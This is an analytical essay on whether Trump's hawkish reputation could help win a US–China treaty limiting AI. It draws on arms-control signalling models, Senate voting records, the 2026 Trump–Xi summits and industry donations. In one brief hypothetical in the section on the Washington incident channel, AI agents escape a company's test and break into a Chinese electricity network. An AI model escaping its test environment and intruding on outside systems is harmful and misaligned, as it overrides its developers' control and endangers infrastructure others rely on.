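Their model assumes that each politician values both spending at home and influence abroad. If a country devotes a share m of its resources to its armed forces and its rival devotes a share r, a politician's satisfaction is

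(1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

The first part is what remains for other uses. The second is the country's share of international influence multiplied by g, which is higher for hawks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that both countries spend 25%, that a treaty would cut this to 16%, and that g is 2 for a hawk and 0.5 for a dove.

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the US cuts, because its rival cheats |
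|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.75 | 1.84 | 1.62 |
| Dove | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

A hawkish leader would sign only if he expected the rival to comply, while a dovish one would sign in either case because he wants to spend less on the armed forces anyway. Senators who can't judge the rival's intentions therefore learn something from a hawk's signature but very little from a dove's.

The hawkish president in the Nixon story has to be moderate enough to want a deal. An extreme hawk would refuse even the smallest cuts that the rival requires, so no treaty would reach the Senate.

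A dovish president can gain credibility for a treaty by winning the support of a senator who knows the subject and has a tougher reputation. That senator may demand concessions in return, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can still trust the endorsement, even if they know about the concessions, because a well-informed hawk would have demanded more to support an unsafe treaty.

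Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of nuclear agreements. In one pair, Nixon and Carter both offered military spending to win support for their SALT agreements. Nixon's spending for SALT I included a new submarine and bomber, which he wanted anyway. Carter had cancelled that bomber and found the spending for SALT II harder to accept. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on defence, wanted the military budget to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation. Carter had requested 3% and agreed to about 4% before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the bargaining.

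The second pair came after the Cold War. President George W. Bush negotiated the Moscow Treaty in five months, and the Senate approved it in 2003 with no votes against. President Obama's New START set broadly similar limits, but he had to promise about $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons. Jon Kyl, the Republican whose support he most wanted, withdrew anyway, and Obama won Senator Bob Corker's endorsement instead. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

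These pairs are informative, but the president was not the only difference within each one. Relations with Moscow were better in 1972 than in late 1979, and Russia had invaded Georgia two years before Obama signed New START. Democrats and Republicans had also moved further apart since 2003.

The wider voting record shows a similar pattern. Kreps and colleagues list 15 agreements with Moscow since 1945. The Senate eventually approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. This gap in success rates may be chance, since both failures would fall on the Democratic side one time in seven even if the president's party made no difference. The margins differ more, with approved agreements signed by Republicans drawing about three votes against on average, compared with 15 for those signed by Democrats. However, the Senate did not approve two of the Republican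 agreements, signed in the 1970s, until 1990.

Party loyalty can explain much of this without any inference about the rival's intentions. Democratic senators usually supported arms control regardless of who signed it, while many Republicans supported it only when the president was a Republican. Nixon's aide Alexander Haig expected trouble from the party's right wing over SALT I but observed that "they have nowhere else to go". Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that genuine hawkishness and a wish to deny the other party a victory produce the same behaviour in their model. The explanation may not matter much to a campaigner who needs votes, but it does matter for predicting whether Republicans would follow a president of their party on a completely different subject.

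### The leader on the other side

The thesis also ignores the other side of the negotiation. Gorbachev was a dove, and he did at least as much as Reagan to end the Cold War. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks have the advantage in democracies and doves in autocracies. An autocrat doesn't have to persuade voters, and the officials who could remove him usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a policy for themselves, so a dove in that position can act on his preferences. Gorbachev replaced his hard-line foreign minister and made proposals that an elected dove might have considered too risky.

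Each leader also preferred the other's type. Gorbachev wanted to deal with Reagan because Americans trusted Reagan, and Nixon had encouraged Gorbachev in 1986 not to wait for a softer president. Reagan liked Gorbachev's willingness to cooperate and had little reason to fear that Soviet public opinion would block a deal. Goldfien finds the same combination in the peace between Israel and Egypt, where Menachem Begin was the elected hawk and Anwar Sadat the autocratic dove.

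Two successful cases with the same combination of leaders can't show how often other combinations succeed, and Goldfien proposes studying all international rivalries to find out. The hawk and dove labels are also uncertain. Goldfien classifies Sadat as a dove because he spoke of peace from the start of his presidency, but Cukierman and Tommasi call him a hawk because he attacked Israel in 1973. Mao Zedong also fits Goldfien's theory poorly. He had fought the United States in Korea and supported revolutions abroad, so he was hardly a dove when he received Nixon.

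There is evidence that doves sometimes bargain better. Clare (2014) argues in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* that a rival will concede more to a dove who faces hawkish opponents at home, because without concessions the next government may be harder to deal with. By that reasoning, Beijing might offer a moderate American president terms it would refuse Trump. In Goldfien's theory, a treaty with China depends as much on Xi's preferences as on Trump's reputation, and electing a hawk in Washington doesn't change Xi's preferences.

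### Would it work for AI?

If Trump proposed limiting AI jointly with Beijing, he would be going against his reputation on both China and AI. He has used tariffs and export controls against China, although he also speaks warmly of Xi, and he has dismissed warnings about AI while relying on support from the technology industry. His proposal would therefore suggest to voters that he had seen something alarming. They would learn little about the danger from the same proposal by Bernie Sanders, because he already wants to ban superintelligence.

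We can use Senate votes on earlier treaties to estimate how much this could matter, assuming that Democrats hold 53 seats after the 2026 election, all 100 senators vote, and each party supports an AI treaty at the rate it supported an earlier one.

| Earlier treaty | President who signed it | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Votes for an AI treaty (67 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Reagan (Republican) | 98% | 91% | 95 |
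| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy (Democrat) | 83% | 76% | 80 |
| New START | Obama (Democrat) | 90% | 32% | 63 |
| Complete test ban, 1999 | Clinton (Democrat) | 100% | 7% | 56 |

The treaty would pass easily if each party supported it at the rate it supported Reagan's treaty in 1988, but it would fail at the rates of 2010. A Republican president's signature could therefore decide whether it passes, provided that Democrats were as willing to support Trump's treaty as they were to support Reagan's.

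The comparison between arms control and AI is weakest on the role of industry. Kreps and colleagues point out that few interest groups engage with arms control, while on subjects like trade, many organised groups have money at stake and inform Congress themselves. The president then has more groups to win over with concessions and less of an information advantage. AI is closer to trade. Companies understand their models better than the White House does, and senators can hear directly from engineers who disagree with the president. Investors who feel betrayed can also fund candidates in either party, whereas the Republican right in 1972 had no other party to turn to.

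Compensation would also be harder to design. Presidents could win support for nuclear treaties by promising submarines and bombers that the treaties allowed. The obvious concessions to AI companies would be faster permits for data centres, cheaper energy or freer sales of chips, all of which would increase the computing power available to anyone who later broke the agreement. Moscow did not object to the extra weapons that Carter and Obama promised, but Beijing might well object to an American building programme that made it easy to resume racing quickly.

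Trump's hawkish reputation would also help to overcome public opposition, which may not be the main obstacle. Mattes and Weeks studied peaceful gestures that the public disliked, whereas most Americans already say they favour international rules for AI. The resistance would come from companies and from senators who oppose regulation. Trump's tough record on China could help him rebut the charge that the treaty is a gift to Beijing, but it would not reassure investors who expect to lose money. To win them over, he would probably need an endorsement from someone the industry trusts, much as Carter needed Nunn's.

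## What did Trump and Xi agree on AI in 2026?

Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The meetings were a first test of the hope that the two men could strike a deal on AI. They agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials say they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. These are political commitments, and none limits the AI that a company may build.

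| Meeting | Result on AI | How the governments recorded it | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | Agreement to start talks between governments | No signed framework | The subjects and the aim of the talks |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Written summaries from both sides, in similar words | What counts as an incident and who answers |
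| Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in major military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Spoken remarks by Trump and his treasury secretary | What "major" and "involved" mean, how anyone would check, and what the guardrails are |

### From Beijing to the first talks

Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company restricted because of its hacking skills, added to the momentum before the Beijing summit. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics systems exposed. She thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to agree on practices for preventing misuse and communicating in a crisis.

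China wanted protection from American models, but the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted other countries to adopt American rules. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and he wanted to write "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and spread them to the rest of the world. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' summaries of the meeting and found that they meant different things by "strategic stability", the summit's main slogan.

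The first talks took about four months to arrange. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington, in what would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators took the American request as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead.

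Bessent called for guardrails in early September, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Trump played down the need for them. He acknowledged that some regulation was necessary but argued that winning the race would itself help with the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026), an Associated Press report. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that the first dialogue took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

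### The Washington channel

On the morning of the main talks, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the summit, the two governments still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to create a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

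The July attack on Hugging Face shows why a channel could be useful. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese electricity network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide quickly whether it was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that neither government has a clear way to convince the other that it isn't attacking.

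In that example, the channel helps only if the American company tells its government in time, the government considers the escape an "incident", and a Chinese official with enough authority answers the phone and believes the message. The two governments' announcements settled none of this. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Choosing a contact is also awkward. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, observed that most governments have no AI department to call, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

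The summit's trade results were much more precise than its AI commitments. The two sides agreed on better tariff terms for about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The AI commitments contained no quantities and, apart from the date of the next exchange, no deadlines, so nobody could check them in the same way.

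As Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News also reported him saying that the US led by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". This second remark may matter more for a treaty, because any agreement that China could verify would require Americans to open something up, even if only records of the chips in their data centres.

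### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Bessent described a slightly more ambitious agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to discuss keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about how far American and Chinese interests would coincide.

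After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced a result about military AI. His interview with CNBC, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* covered, contains three versions of the rule:

- Humans take part in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI does not act autonomously in major military actions.
- Nobody launches a major military operation "without a human being involved".

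These rules would have very different effects. If a general approved an attack and software then chose 200 targets and sent drones to strike them without further human approval, the attack would satisfy the third rule. It would break the first because no human took part in choosing the targets, and it would probably break the second. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, raises the same problem by asking whether a commander would approve the whole operation or each strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) also noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

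A human could also be involved in name only. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. He warned that the pressure to decide quickly could lead commanders to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

The Chinese account was more general. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz reported that China's foreign ministry did not mention any specific limit on weapons, and VOA found no written statement from the talks that mentioned the military agreement. The Shenzhen understanding is broader but much less definite than the one President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024.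 That one covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House put it in writing.

Trump's own announcement was even vaguer. He told NBC News that at least a minimal framework for AI would be positive, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. The next day he told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

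### The change of tone in Washington

In September Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". At the United Nations that month he announced that American government documents would call the technology "super intelligence", because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. By 8 November he had told CBS's *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails", though he rejected any that would leave the US well behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

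Trump's change of tone probably had domestic causes. Democrats had won control of Congress five days before the interview was broadcast, and Trump said he was ready to work with them on safeguards. KJZZ also mentions a growing number of technology outages, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Xi had called for human control all along, so his position cannot explain why Trump's changed in November. Trump had not given up his older view either, and VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

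Trump also claimed in the interview that China "has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. This is wrong, because Chinese rules have required security assessments for many public AI services since August 2023. But most of those rules concern chatbot output and would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

Trump's officials disagree openly about selling chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours sales, while Bessent is more hawkish. Bessent has also been the main promoter of the AI talks, which shows that an official can be tough on chips and still support dialogue, much as Beall recommended with his "competition floor". Greer called advanced chips the "crown jewels" of American technology and kept them out of the September negotiations.

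On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Xi still met Trump and discussed AI. This weakens the fear that export controls would prevent any conversation, but it does not settle the disagreement between Singer and Beall over the failed Geneva talks, because Washington asked Beijing to give up almost nothing in 2026.

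On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, had introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces. If Congress passed them, the American side of the Shenzhen understanding would gain some legal force, whatever China did.

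### Would Xi follow if Trump led?

The Baruch coalition's plan assumes that Xi is already willing and that Trump is the missing partner. Xi's public statements in 2026 are consistent with this. At the September summit, he said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Chinese summary of the talks also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent AI misuse. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* contrasted this emphasis on oversight with Trump's emphasis on leading the race.

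Calls for human control are cheap, though, because a leader who would reject a treaty can make them too. Bayes' rule shows how little they should change anyone's mind. Let p be the chance, before he speaks, that Xi would accept a strict treaty. Let a be the chance that a willing Xi would take a certain step, and b the chance that an unwilling Xi would take it too. After he takes the step, the chance that he is willing becomes

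(p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose that p is 30%. The other figures are also invented.

| Step | Chance if willing (a) | Chance if unwilling (b) | New estimate that Xi is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for human control in a speech | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Lets American inspectors into one large data centre | 40% | 4% | 81% |

Everything Xi did publicly about AI at the three summits resembles the first row. Steps that required him to give up more would be far more informative, but Trump offered nothing in return for them, so Xi had little reason to take one.

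Two events in 2026 offer small tests of whether Beijing follows an American lead. Bessent pushed for an incident channel in the meetings before the September summit, and China accepted it and described it in nearly the same words as the White House. In November, American officials announced a rule on military AI, but the Chinese summary used only a general phrase. Beijing may have wanted to avoid committing itself, or Bessent may have made a loose conversation sound like an agreement. Either way, China endorsed the American position more clearly on the incident channel, which committed it to less than the military rule would have.

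The public evidence on slowing AI development goes against the coalition. ABP Live reported in September that Trump and Xi both resisted calls from parts of the American technology industry to slow down. In the DigiChina forum, Lee expects China to write rules while speeding up the use of AI agents, because Beijing sees agents as a chance to overtake the United States. Human control, as Xi uses the phrase, is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible.

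Xi could still be privately open to a joint halt. He would have had good reason not to say so while Trump was promising to race, since he might have ended up restraining only Chinese companies. But this argument would fit almost any Chinese statement, so it works better as a reason for Washington to make an offer than as evidence of how Xi would reply.

### Hopes and forecasts compared

Of the proposals that advocates made before the summits, the least demanding came closest to success.

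| Proposal | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Beall: a sentence on shared risk and an official contact on each side | Largely achieved in September, though the governments did not name the contacts |
| Salvador: measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists | A Chinese statement about jointly preventing misuse, without specific measures |
| Altman: shared standards and testing, with oversight | Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods, without common standards or oversight |
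| Brundage and Werner: verified guardrails | Trump announced guardrails but no content and no verification |
| Baruch coalition and Hausenloy: a ban on superintelligence | Neither leader proposed one |

The failure to agree a treaty is weak evidence about whether the coalition's own estimate of 1–3% was right, because a plan with such low odds nearly always fails. The lack of earlier steps is stronger evidence. A president moving towards a ban would probably first say that some AI systems should not be built, ask his officials for options or sound out senators. Trump instead spent September promising not to slow down, and in November he wanted only "minimal" or "moderate" rules.

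Analysts correctly expected modest results from the September summit. CNN predicted limited steps on AI and no equivalent of the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, according to Newsbomb's Greek-language article *Γιατί η σύνοδος κορυφής Τραμπ-Σι μπορεί να είναι περισσότερο θέαμα παρά ουσία*. CNN reasoned that Chinese diplomats normally negotiate a summit's outcome in advance, which leaves the two leaders little room for surprises. That is a problem for any plan that relies on Trump's talent for improvised deals.

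Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought in November that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Predicting that a summit will not produce a breakthrough is usually safe, so these correct forecasts don't show much insight. Chan's explanation for the talks is more useful. He thinks Trump felt free to approve them because he was confident the US was ahead, which matches what Bessent said in May. But Trump also gives the American lead as his reason for refusing to slow down or share information. If China caught up, Trump might have more reason to want limits but find it politically harder to negotiate them.

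### First step or substitute?

In a more hopeful reading, talks like these can lead to limits on AI, because officials learn whom to call, agree on definitions and find out which promises the other side keeps. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told CBS News that regular contact between officials could make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. Trade offers a recent example. In May the governments agreed to create a Board of Trade, and by late September it was operating and they had agreed on the amount of goods that would receive better tariff terms.

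In the other reading, the talks take the place of limits on AI. A working hotline makes the AI race less dangerous, so both countries may feel more comfortable continuing it. Each leader can also point to the dialogue as evidence that he is acting on AI. Bessent came close to saying this when he told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the US had to stay ahead in that competition.

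History supports both readings. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty about six weeks later. But the test-ban talks had begun long before the hotline, and the arms race continued for decades. A hotline can also fail when a government needs it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The Geneva talks on AI had no second round before Biden left office.

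Some future events would help to separate the two readings:

| Subject | Expected if the talks lead to limits | Expected if the talks replace limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Both governments agree on a test result at which a developer must stop | Officials exchange general advice |
| Military AI | Both publish the same rule and change their orders to match | Each keeps its own account of the conversation |
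| Domestic law | Trump asks Congress for rules that match what he wants from China | The White House cites the talks as a reason to oppose new rules |
| Cost | At least one side gives up something it wanted to build | Both carry on with all their plans |

This table omits the incident channel because it could work well under either reading. Two governments that intend to race for decades would still want to avoid an accidental war. The most informative sign is how much an agreement requires each government to give up, which is also why agreeing to an inspection would reveal more about Xi than a speech would.

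The next chance for new evidence is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Trade may take up much of their attention. Their truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Washington accuses Beijing of breaking a promise on rare earths, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to adopt a "pact" on common AI standards in Manchester in November 2027. Politico expects him to begin with private talks and avoid any major move in Miami, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. He will need both Washington and Beijing to agree, so his draft could show whether either will accept a standard that its own companies might fail.

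## Are a leader's personal incentives a sound basis for a treaty?

Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax in September 2026 and announced "joint guardrails" with China two months later. Advocates have a chance to persuade a president who changes position this easily, but an agreement that rests on his personal wishes could fail. The AI industry may have more to offer him than advocates do. He may be satisfied with a signing ceremony and care little about what the text requires. Even if he concludes a strong treaty, his successor can withdraw from it.

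### What the industry can offer

Commenting on one of the Baruch coalition's appeals on an online forum, a critic wrote that the coalition could never pay as much as OpenAI, so the industry would write American AI rules for as long as Trump was president. The critic called such payments bribes, although the ones on public record are disclosed political donations, which are legal.

The critic also argued that Trump had rejected treaties before and would probably reject the next one, comparing him to a "defectbot", a program that never cooperates however often a game is repeated. The coalition often described a Trump treaty as a surprise, and the critic replied that calling it surprising amounts to admitting it is unlikely. On this view, safety advocates should help remove Trump from office.

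Guerreschi answered that removal was very unlikely and would make Vance president, which he thought would suit the coalition's plan even better. He believed influential people around Trump could persuade him, "even if for the wrong reason", such as vanity. He also thought low ratings made Trump more willing to listen to people he trusts.

Guerreschi is probably right that Trump would be hard to remove from office. Convicting an impeached president takes two thirds of the senators present, the same share as approving a treaty, and the Senate has never convicted one. But being hard to remove doesn't make Trump more likely to sign a treaty.

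The claim about money is easier to check. Schouten (2026) reported in *Trump’s super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace* that Brockman of OpenAI gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums). The gift was nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of that year. In December Trump signed an order that seeks to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules, which OpenAI executives and others in the industry had criticised as a patchwork.

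This sequence doesn't prove that the donation changed anything. Trump had called for a single federal standard in July 2025, before Brockman gave the money, and donors often give to politicians who already agree with them. Brockman said he wanted to support innovation and dialogue between government and the technology sector. Even so, a president who wanted to keep such donors would have a reason to avoid a treaty that hurt their companies.

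| Who raised or gave the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, to MAGA Inc. | $25 million | Supporting Trump's agenda and allies |
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Electing opponents of strict AI regulation |
| Public First Action | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic | Electing supporters of more oversight |
| Baruch coalition | $70,000 | Persuading the people around Trump |

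The figures for the two election groups come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Brockman's donation was about 360 times the total funding that the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI listed.

Trump can't run again, but he can still use political money, for example to reward allies and punish opponents in his party. Crosby and Sims (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money*, quote him calling the super PAC's funds "my money that I control", although the law forbids him from controlling them directly. They report that many large donors were seeking favourable treatment from his administration or had recently received it. According to MAGA Inc.'s *FEC FORM 3X* (2026), the group spent $471 million between 1 January and 23 November 2026 and had only $3.5 million left. If Trump wants to rebuild its funds before the 2028 primaries, he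 will need his donors again.

Spending on congressional races is more evenly matched. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC count of official filings up to 20 October. By then, groups favouring stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million on federal races and Leading the Future about $34 million. But NDTV Profit points out that blocking a law is easier than passing one, and blocking a treaty is easier still because opponents need only 34 senators.

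The critic's argument is weaker where it treats the industry as a single bloc. Altman wants an agreement between Trump and Xi, while his colleague Brockman gave money to a fund for a president who was promising to race. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from the group in October. A company might also welcome a mild agreement that made its Chinese rivals pass the same tests. The industry's money is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a halt than to the modest deals that Altman and Beall propose.

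The coalition hopes to recruit people who already have influence rather than outbid the industry. Its targets include Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections. A sympathetic commenter on the same appeal doubted that such poorly connected outsiders could persuade the powerful. Guerreschi replied that he grew up among the very wealthy and that his US tour had exceeded its target for meetings. His background may explain how he gets meetings, but each of these advisers has his own requests to make of the president, and Guerreschi has to convince them to use their influence for the treaty instead.

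A leader's vanity and desire for a legacy can also work for or against a treaty. Brundage and Werner think an AI deal with China could define Trump's legacy. Alex Conant, a Republican consultant who works with AI companies, instead called the build-up of American AI "arguably a legacy on par with our greatest presidents" in Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* Trump could therefore satisfy his desire for a legacy by building data centres, without having to persuade Xi or the Senate.

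Trump's past conduct is a good reason to start from a low estimate of the chance that he would support a treaty. Perry World House described his administration as "aggressively dismissing global governance for AI", and he left several international agreements in his first term. But he has also reversed himself when the politics changed, as when he tried to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok in 2020 and then kept it running in 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May 2026 that supporters of the fastest possible AI development were losing influence in his administration. It expected one result to be a push for tighter export controls, so that loss of influence did not necessarily help the campaign for a treaty.

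### When a ceremony is enough

Trump's meeting with the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in Singapore on 12 June 2018 is the obvious precedent for a personal deal with little substance. The two men, who had traded insults and threats the year before, signed a joint statement with four points (White House, 2018): new relations between their countries, a "lasting and stable peace regime", the recovery of the remains of missing soldiers, and North Korea's commitment "to work toward complete denuclearization" of the Korean peninsula. They set no timetable for disarmament, named no weapons and arranged no inspections.

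The United States had long demanded more. *Singapore summit agreement recycles old deals, defers the hard work* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) noted that Trump left out the standard American phrase "complete, verifiable, irreversible denuclearization". *Summit Reflects New Attitudes, Old Challenges* (Davenport, 2018) reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had called this the only outcome Washington would accept the day before the summit. When reporters asked afterwards why the statement didn't mention verification, he said the word "complete" covered it. Back in Washington, Trump tweeted that "there is no longer a nuclear threat from North Korea."

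Both leaders gained from the meeting anyway. Kim became the first North Korean leader to meet a sitting American president, and Trump suspended military exercises with South Korea, which surprised the South Korean government. Trump got a historic photograph and a success to announce.

North Korea continued its weapons programme after the Singapore summit. At the time of the summit, independent experts thought it had enough material for 20 to 60 bombs, Dawn reported. A year later, the Heritage Foundation's *One Year After Singapore* cited an estimate that the country was still producing seven nuclear weapons a year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that by January 2026 North Korea had about 60 finished warheads and material for at least 30 more, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. Trump put the number of warheads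 at 57 in August 2026, and South Korea's defence minister put it at 80 to 120, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026).

The summit still had some value. Unal (2018), in *US–North Korea Summit Statement Lacks Definition*, accepted that it was a success if the aim was to start high-level negotiations. Davenport thought the two leaders had stepped back from moving towards war, and North Korea did not test another intercontinental missile until 2022. An empty AI agreement could likewise calm a crisis while both countries kept building more dangerous systems.

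Trump's next meeting with Kim, in Hanoi in February 2019, is evidence against the idea that he will sign anything. North Korea offered to close its best-known nuclear site, Yongbyon, in return for relief from the main economic sanctions. The Americans also wanted it to disclose other plants. The meeting ended early and the leaders cancelled a planned signing ceremony, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The February 2019 Trump-Kim Hanoi Summit*. Trump gave up the publicity because he thought the terms were poor. By then, though, he could already claim credit for Singapore, and the two sides still had no shared definition of denuclearization.

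Agreements written more carefully than this one have failed because their wording was vague. In February 2012 North Korea agreed to stop testing long-range missiles, and weeks later it launched a rocket to put a satellite into orbit. The Americans thought the agreement covered satellite launches, but the North Koreans said it didn't. An AI agreement could break down in the same way. If the two governments promised to stop "training" more powerful models, a company might improve an existing model by letting it use far more computing power on each answer. The governments would then disagree about whether this was a violation or ordinary use.

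Beall (2026) wanted Trump to leave Beijing with a mandate for a framework that "holds regardless of how the rest of the relationship moves". A mandate for further talks may not be enough, because Trump and Kim had one too, with a promise of negotiations "at the earliest possible date" and Pompeo in charge of the American side. Advocates would do better to tie the leader's credit to something others can check. Reagan did this with the INF Treaty by repeating the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", which made the inspections part of his success.

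Trump's 2020 trade agreement with China also had a grand White House ceremony, but it set a numerical target. China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics later calculated that it had bought none of the extra amount, partly because of the pandemic. The target didn't make China comply, but it let everyone see that China had fallen short, which a promise of "joint guardrails" would not do.

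### Does unpopularity make a leader bolder?

The coalition sees Trump's unpopularity as an advantage. The critic compared this to betting on a gambler because he is $10,000 in debt and needs to win. The debt shows that he has been betting badly, and it doesn't make him any better at it.

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models leaders who know more than their citizens about a foreign military intervention. If a war is going badly, a leader may expect to lose office when it ends. Fighting on gives him a small chance of winning and staying in office. If he loses, he is out of office anyway, and the citizens bear most of the extra harm. He therefore has a reason to keep fighting even when the gamble is bad for the country.

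An invented example shows how the choice works. Suppose a leader needs 45% approval to stay in office and can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Possible effect on approval | Average effect | Chance of reaching 45%, starting at 37% | Chance of keeping 45%, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | No change | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| AI treaty with a rival | 25% chance of +12, 75% chance of −6 | −1.5 | 25% | 25% |
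| All-out AI race | 30% chance of +10, 70% chance of −8 | −2.6 | 30% | 30% |
| Military confrontation | 35% chance of +10, 65% chance of −12 | −4.3 | 35% | 35% |

A leader at 50% carries on as before. A leader at 37% is certain to lose office if he does that, so he gambles on the confrontation, even though it has the worst average effect. He would choose the treaty instead if its chance of success rose from 25% to 40%. Guerreschi is therefore right that an unpopular leader is more willing to take risks. But Downs and Rocke built the model to explain why leaders keep fighting wars, and it gives no reason to expect such a leader to gamble on a treaty in particular.

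It also fits Trump imperfectly, because the Constitution bars him from a third term, so higher approval can't win him re-election. He may want to protect his party in 2028, limit the investigations of a Democratic Congress or improve his place in history, but none of these has a threshold like an election's. Even a ruined reputation can get worse, so he has more to lose than the leader in the table.

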